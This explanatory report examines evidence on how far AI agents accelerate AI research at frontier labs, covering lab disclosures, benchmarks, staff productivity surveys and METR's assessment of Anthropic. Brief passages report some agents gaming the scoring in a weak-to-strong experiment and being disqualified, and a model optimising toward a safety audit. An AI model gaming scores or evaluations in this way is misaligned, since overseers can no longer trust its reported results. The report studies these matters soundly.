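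"Helped generate" could mean, for example, that an agent proposed a hypothesis nobody at OpenAI had considered, or that a researcher asked for fifty small training runs and noticed an important pattern in the agent's chart of the results. The second would be closer to the work described in the spring of 2026 by an Anthropic employee, who said that people there have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Telling the two apart would require a record of the sessions that led to the insight, because people often misremember who first suggested something after weeks of back and forth.

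The interviewees' testimony is more believable because they also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (low-quality output). One researcher nevertheless had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

The insights probably also had to pass the usual tests at scale before they reached a core training run. Not every idea from an agent would pass. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's agents found a successful approach to an alignment problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

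### Google's agents and their computing budget

In Google DeepMind's newest disclosure, made on its podcast on 19 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said that agents already control part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets for them. Kavukcuoglu said the lab is still far from full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

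How much independence agents have in choosing experiments depends on the range open to them. An agent with a fixed number of chips might pick which of forty learning rates to try next, but engineers have used much simpler software for this kind of search for years. An agent would have more independence if it set research priorities, for example by deciding whether to study learning rates at all or use the chips to work on better data instead. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still set most of these priorities.

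Google has not disclosed what share of its computing power the agents control, or how much of the recent models' improvement came from automated research. Kavukcuoglu credits AI with helping to speed up releases, and Google has released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) since October. But release dates also depend on staffing, chips and commercial decisions, so they are poor evidence of what the agents contributed. The AlphaEvolve claim was much smaller, a 1% saving in training time, but it linked specific agent work to a measured result.

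### Why success stories can't show how often agents succeed

If Claude found the faulty flag in two hours, then an agent can diagnose at least some failures on a live cluster. Estimating how often agents succeed would also require information about the failures they did not solve. If engineers gave agents 200 incidents in a year and the company published only the most impressive result, readers would see the same story whether the agents had solved 20 of them or 180.

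Failed attempts also take up engineers' time. If an agent saves an engineer two days on one incident but wastes half a day on each of the next four, the engineer has gained nothing overall. A report on only the first incident would suggest a large improvement.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the choice of cases can matter. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, had the better suggestion 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20%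 of the time.

Anthropic disclosed both results and warned that the first was not a like-for-like comparison of human and AI judgement. Published success stories usually don't include a second set of cases.

OpenAI's mathematical work is a partial example of better reporting. On 6 October 2026, the company released a collection of results from an internal model, along with a public revision history. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI chose which results to include, but readers could see which ones had failed after publication. A similar record for model development would list the changes that agents proposed, including those that failed in testing, and show which ones went into a core training run.

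## Tests of how well agents do AI research

Company logs cover the tasks researchers delegated, and they seldom show how a person would have done on the same task. A controlled test fixes the task and the scoring, so developers can compare models with each other and sometimes with people. But developers can build these tests only for work that someone knows how to score.

### Speeding up a training program

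Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model. It reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude Mythos 5 later made it 69.61 times as fast, according to the training company Data Science Dojo.

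The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A fiftyfold gain may be possible if the code leaves a chip idle most of the time, but the gain may be only a few per cent if engineers have tuned it for years. Anthropic warns against treating the multiple as a real-world training speed-up for this reason. It gives more weight to the comparisons between models and with the person, since they all start from the same code. The human result also covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how much a person would speed up the code in a week.

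### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which agents worked on the more open problem of whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. The study used two small open models. The weak one labelled training examples, for instance by picking the better of two chat replies, and the strong one, about eight times as large, learned from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that kept the strong model from copying the weak model's mistakes.

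The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. Let *w* be the weak teacher's test score, *c* the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and *m* its score when it trains with the new method and only the weak teacher's help. Then:

share recovered = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5. One that leaves it at 60% scores 0, and one that lowers it to 58% scores −0.1.

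Two members of the team spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. With the invented scores above, the people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including the computing power for their experiments.

If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a follow-up study, their time would have cost $16,800, not counting computing. The agents' work therefore cost a similar amount and produced a much better result.

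The people and the agents had slightly different tasks, however. The people tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the code for the existing methods. One agent recovered 75% of the gap by keeping only the half of the training examples on which the teacher's labels best fitted patterns inside the strong model. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see a score for each, which let them tailor their methods to the test. Some gamed the scoring outright, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

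Wen and colleagues checked for this kind of tailoring by trying two of the agents' methods on new types of task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding figure was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

One method did less well when Wen and colleagues adapted it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The method uses the strong model's own preferences between pairs of answers to estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong and correct those labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help much. The team tried only this method, with a simple way of reading the preferences, so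 the result is weak evidence about how the others would do. It is still a reason for caution about research on small models, because a method may depend on some feature of the model it was developed on.

Besides choosing the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the people had. A fixed workflow hurt the agents' results because it led them to run full experiments before trying a small one.

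### A larger human comparison

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared agents with 28 experienced safety researchers in an August 2026 follow-up. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a way to train a particular fault, such as deception or flattery, out of a model. Teams of five agents worked on the same faults for up to 48 hours. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while people closed 20%.

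Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison because the agents could test and revise their methods, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 had a true score of 50 and measurement error typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest would still be about 58 by chance.

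The agents' methods may also have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell for all ten faults studied, although each drop was small enough that it could have been noise.

The follow-up was also closer to production training than the April study. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released model, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the true difference between the two versions is probably larger than seven points.

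### Judging the next step

In all these experiments, the agents could see from a score whether an idea had worked. Anthropic's next-step test covers the choice of what to try next when an investigation isn't going well, which researchers make without a score. At moments when a researcher had taken a detour, Mythos Preview scored 64%, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

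A model can win most of these contests without having better judgement than the researcher. Suppose both choose a good step 70% of the time. Anthropic picks only moments when the researcher chose badly, and the model still chooses well at 70% of them, so it wins 70% of the contests. The same selection effect works against the model at moments when the researcher chose well, which helps explain why the models did so much worse there.

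A further complication is that the grader could see how the researcher's detour turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might also have failed.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because every model was tested on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points in either direction. The models probably got better at this, but the test can't show how close they are to a researcher's judgement over a whole project.

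### Improving code that people have already tuned

To study what happens when the easy gains are gone, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a measure in July 2026 called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The budget covers either the person's wages or the agent's running costs and experiments. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

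METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and used an AI model's estimates of the work behind other records. It concluded that each further 1% reduction in time took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

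METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their programs to rule out lucky timings. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. A person would gain about 1.3% with $3,300, the same as Opus 4.8 did, and about 4% with the full $10,000.

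These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is rough:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But cheaper experiments would not have given the agents better ideas. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but would have accepted roughly 70% of them.

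The contrast with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up makes sense because Anthropic's starting code had plenty of room for improvement, while dozens of people had already competed to make the speedrun code faster. Frontier labs have also tuned their training code for years, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much an agent working alone could improve it. However, both companies have since released stronger models, and METR's results cover only one problem.

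Researchers at the labs seldom let agents work entirely alone, so METR has also begun to test people and agents together. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helped compared with no AI.

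### Benchmarks that models outgrow

In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum to be compared. METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, gave agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems under the same time limits. Agents did better under short limits, but people did better under long ones because they kept finding improvements after the agents no longer could.

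METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a similar problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything that takes a person up to 10 hours, and the suite has few longer tasks, its time horizon could be 12 hours or 60. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR (2026) had expanded its suite by then and described even the expanded version as nearly saturated.

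METR released a harder suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

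Anthropic has largely given up on its older tests. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). It now relies partly on CoBench, which uses real problems that its engineers solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time and has to find the cause. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5.

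Public benchmarks have moved towards larger pieces of research. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, an agent gets a base model and has to turn it into a useful assistant. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the original developers' own versions. By October, *Athanor* (2026) reported that four agents working together had brought a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, up to the level of its developer's own version in 104 hours. The agents mostly recombined known methods and merged one another's models. The two tests differ, so better models don't account for all of the improvement.

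Other recent results show how uneven the agents still are. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven frontier models on 36 long research tasks, with three attempts at each. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was 0.237 when the three attempts were averaged, but 0.122 when only the best attempt counted. This means the weaker models could often get a good result, but less reliably. A lab can make up for much of this by running an agent several times and keeping the best result, provided it can easily tell which one is best. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) covers nine efficiency goals and found that ideas from one search could give another a head start. It does not try to measure scientific novelty.

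### When nobody supplies the score

Nearly all these tests have clear goals, quick feedback and results that are cheap to check. In the August study, a training run took about 30 minutes, so an agent could fit up to 96 runs into 48 hours. If each run took two weeks, as a large experiment at a frontier lab might, 96 runs in a row would take almost four years. Checking can also be expensive, because the value of a new pretraining method may only become clear after a company has spent millions of dollars training a large model with it.

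However, a clear score isn't always enough for agents to do well. Owen and Bye tested whether agents could come up with a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A typical human team might also have fallen well short, because most ideas that researchers try don't work, and the published technique was one that did.

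Agents have had trouble when they must also decide what counts as success. In FrontierML, a benchmark from the company Synthetic Sciences, agents get 12 hours for each of 25 research problems and must design their own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to write whole papers answering the main questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

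The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on results from small, artificial datasets, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

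Kirgis and colleagues' test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses, though that agent used up its budget in just over two days. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

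These weaknesses would matter less if most progress came from improving metrics that a lab already tracks, because agents could then speed up much of the work without writing a good paper. Anthropic's view that the field is mostly incremental suggests this is the case, but Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development consists of such improvements.

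## What researchers say about their own speed

The simplest way to find out how much agents help researchers is to ask the researchers who use them. Their answers are estimates of uplift, which is how much more a researcher produces with AI than they would without it. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because a researcher can't work through the same month both with and without agents.

### Anthropic's polls

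In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much they produced using Claude Mythos Preview, relative to what they would produce without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases. It still finds the overall picture plausible and says a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

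An earlier staff survey was much weaker evidence. Anthropic cited it in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument and accepted its conclusion on other evidence, but found the survey largely uninformative about the risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR (2026), the company's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people, so a single answer shifts the result by more than five percentage points.

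### What OpenAI's staff would give up

In OpenAI's autumn 2026 survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI.

If that is the most they would give up, six people with agents are worth about as much to them as ten people without, an uplift of about 1.7 times per person. A researcher who believed in a fourfold uplift should be willing to give up 75% of the team. The OpenAI survey came at least five months after Anthropic's poll, when the agents were better, yet it implies a much smaller gain. The two companies' staff may differ, but the difference between the questions probably matters a lot too, because losing four named colleagues is easier to picture than last month without AI.

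The conversion is rough because a team's output doesn't fall in exact proportion to the number of people it loses, and because a manager might accept a smaller team for three months but not for three years.

In interviews, OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop" and weak research judgement. Those complaints are compatible with the 40% trade if agents replace a lot of labour but little of the judgement that directs it. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, made a similar comparison in July 2026, when he told The Information's Palazzolo that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Interns usually work on problems that someone else has picked.

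### Why people misjudge their own speed

People who use AI often take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the person seems to work 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is of little use, the person has produced no more value than before, and perhaps slightly less.

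METR tried to separate gains in speed from gains in the value of work in a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value, meaning what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable, was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

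Anthropic's poll tried to exclude extra work by asking only about projects that people would have done regardless, but that wording may not have been enough. A researcher on a long-planned project can still use Claude to build three dashboards for it that nobody would have built by hand. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys do count such tasks, which would inflate their estimates.

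Checking time is also easy to leave out. Suppose an agent writes a data pipeline in 20 minutes that would have taken a researcher four hours. If the researcher remembers only the 20 minutes, the work will seem to have gone 12 times as fast. But if they also spent an hour reading the code and two hours the following week finding a bug in it, the work went only 1.2 times as fast. Other people do some of the checking, so even a careful respondent may not know about it. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

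Even people who account for all this may have different comparisons in mind. METR asked one question in three ways: how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the last. The answers to those two questions differed noticeably, though METR intended the wording to make them match.

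The highest estimates look especially doubtful. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about its earlier research on overestimates and corrected for it. But they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with the work they do.

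### METR's trial and its follow-up

That research was a randomised trial from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The two sets of tasks should therefore be equally hard on average, so a difference in time would reflect the tools.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR puts the average error in the developers' own estimates at 40 percentage points, which means they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

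AI tools have improved so much since the trial that its result is no longer a good measure of their effect. The trial still gives reason to be cautious about self-reports, because these developers knew their projects well and had just finished the tasks, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

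METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI cuts the time by almost half. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no benefit.

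METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept a ban on AI. Some of those who stayed were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, so they could not easily say how long either had taken.

The data offer some evidence that the missing tasks mattered. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not judge by how much.

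METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. METR based its view partly on conversations with participants, the kind of testimony that the first trial had discredited. Its later pilot used a fixed script to stop participants from choosing their tasks, but all of them had AI.

### The dispute over the fourfold figure

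Anthropic first published the fourfold estimate in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanies a new model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied in April 2026 that the card did not explain what the number meant. It set out four possible meanings:

| Meaning of uplift | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to match the current arrangement? |
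| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger would the staff have to be, without AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the work, such as lines of code, comes from AI? |

The same number is much more impressive under some of these meanings than others. If each step of an investigation depends on the one before, a researcher who works four times as fast finishes in a quarter of the time, while four researchers at normal speed may hardly finish sooner than one. Last week's work also includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick, so it could have taken four times as long by hand even if AI wasn't worth nearly that much.

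Redwood Research is most interested in serial acceleration. A fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. It guesses, with little confidence, that the gain is about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. It also suspects that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4.

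Part of the case is that a true fourfold gain would be startling enough for Redwood Research to cut its median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3. This is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the staff were wrong. Redwood Research hadn't measured Anthropic's productivity either, so the dispute is between the impressions of people who use the tools all day and the judgement of outsiders who have defined the question more carefully.

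Anthropic has since published more about its method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, including the restriction to projects that people would have done anyway. It also argues that the poll fits its other data, particularly the eightfold rise in merged code. But the two measures are not fully independent, because Claude's large output of code raises the code count and may also lead researchers who see it to give higher estimates.

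In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate, from the number of lines of code alone, how much coding agents had increased researchers' output at Anthropic. Kwa concluded that they had more than doubled it, provided each line was as useful as a line from before 2025. This is a personal view that some of Kwa's colleagues dispute.

That condition is crucial. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. But if the extra code is so padded or unimportant that the total is worth only three times as much as before, research output rises to about 1.7 times its old level, close to Redwood Research's guess. Anthropic says its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, though many thought it was worse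 than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026.

Developers in METR's first trial thought their tasks had taken about 80% of the usual time, but the tasks had taken 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their fourfold estimate would shrink to about 2.7, which is still a large gain. However, a trial of sixteen developers using older tools can't establish a reliable correction for researchers at a frontier lab.

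### What surveys can still reveal

A survey can show a trend even if every answer is too high. If people always overestimate their uplift by half, a rise from 1.5 to 3 still means their true uplift doubled. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. However, they gave all three figures in one sitting, so the trend depends on their memory and expectations. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also show how well they predicted their own gains.

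Staff can also report where work gets stuck without estimating how many times faster they work. Besides the shortage of code reviewers, Anthropic describes having far more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Some of its employees worry about losing track of their own work. One said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Usage logs would not show this, and a researcher who has lost track of the work is in a poor position to correct an agent.

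METR and Redwood Research both want better surveys inside AI companies, but they would survey different people. METR recommends managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the value of other people's work more soberly than those people do themselves. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample, and would like an outside organisation to run the survey.

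METR also suggests making the questions less hypothetical. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of the tools. It proposes asking employers what they would accept to go without AI, and asking workers with a real chance that they will lose access for a month. Workers would then have a reason to answer carefully, and the work of those who lost access would show how much they could do without AI. A lab that tried this would have to accept slowing down some of its researchers.

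## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey and also objected that the company had overlooked an important case, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it. METR asked for evidence that would reveal such a speedup early, and by the autumn it was collecting some itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up work at a single lab.

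The assessment is about acceleration, meaning how much faster models improve than they did in an earlier period, whatever the cause. It does not cover the uplift of individual researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the difference to AI.

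### Access and independence

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

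Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to do so. METR therefore relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them.

METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged a less direct pressure, since companies may be less willing to give it access again if it criticises their redactions.

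METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic had reasons both to welcome and to dislike the result. It was about to go public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid progress made that call more awkward because Anthropic itself was speeding up.

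### How the index turns test results into one score

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An index is necessary because individual benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and a test hard enough for a late-2026 model would have given an early-2024 model a score near zero.

The index gets around this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*. In a common form of the method, the expected score is:

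score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known results at once. No model has to take every test, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines its results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two datasets overlap little, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

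The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are a problem. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, raising a model's capability from 150 to 160 raises its score from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 190 to 200 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain that a few badly written questions could hide. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least certain, though they matter most for deciding whether progress has sped up.

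### Comparing the slopes

With a score for each model, the rest of the calculation is short:

1. Plot each model's score against its date. For an unreleased model, METR used the day when most Anthropic employees gained access to it.
2. Fit a straight line to the scores from March 2024 to October 2025.
3. Fit a second line to the scores since October 2025.
4. Divide the slope of the second line by the slope of the first.

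METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and used a recent trend of about 29 points a year. Dividing that trend by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 23 months to gain the 29 points it now gains in 12.

A doubled slope means that scores are rising twice as fast, not that the models are twice as good. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, which came out almost 14 months later, scores 150. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and GPT-5 is not 15% more capable in any useful sense. As dprkay notes, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, the length of task that models can handle. If the time horizon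 used to double every six months, a doubled slope would mean that it now doubles every three.

A company could also gain many points in one year without changing its underlying pace. Suppose that the index stands at 100 in October 2025 and has been rising by 15 points a year:

| What happens next | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 115 | 130 |
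| The slope doubles | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| One jump of 15 points, then the old slope | 100 | 130 | 145 |

The doubled slope and the single jump predict the same score after one year but very different scores for the second year. METR had only one year of data after the break.

### A jump or a lasting change

One obvious possible cause of a jump was Mythos, a family of models larger than the Opus line, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. A single increase in model size could raise the index once without changing its pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could make this case.

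The unreleased models continued along the steeper line after Mythos Preview, which made a lasting change look more plausible to METR. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had calculated earlier in the system card for a Haiku model.

Progress may have both jumped at Mythos and sped up. When dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models and allowed for a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to get used to the new model raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but admits that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. This is one commenter's replotting of a chart, done with Claude's help, but it shows that reasonable choices about a small number of points can change the result by several tenths.

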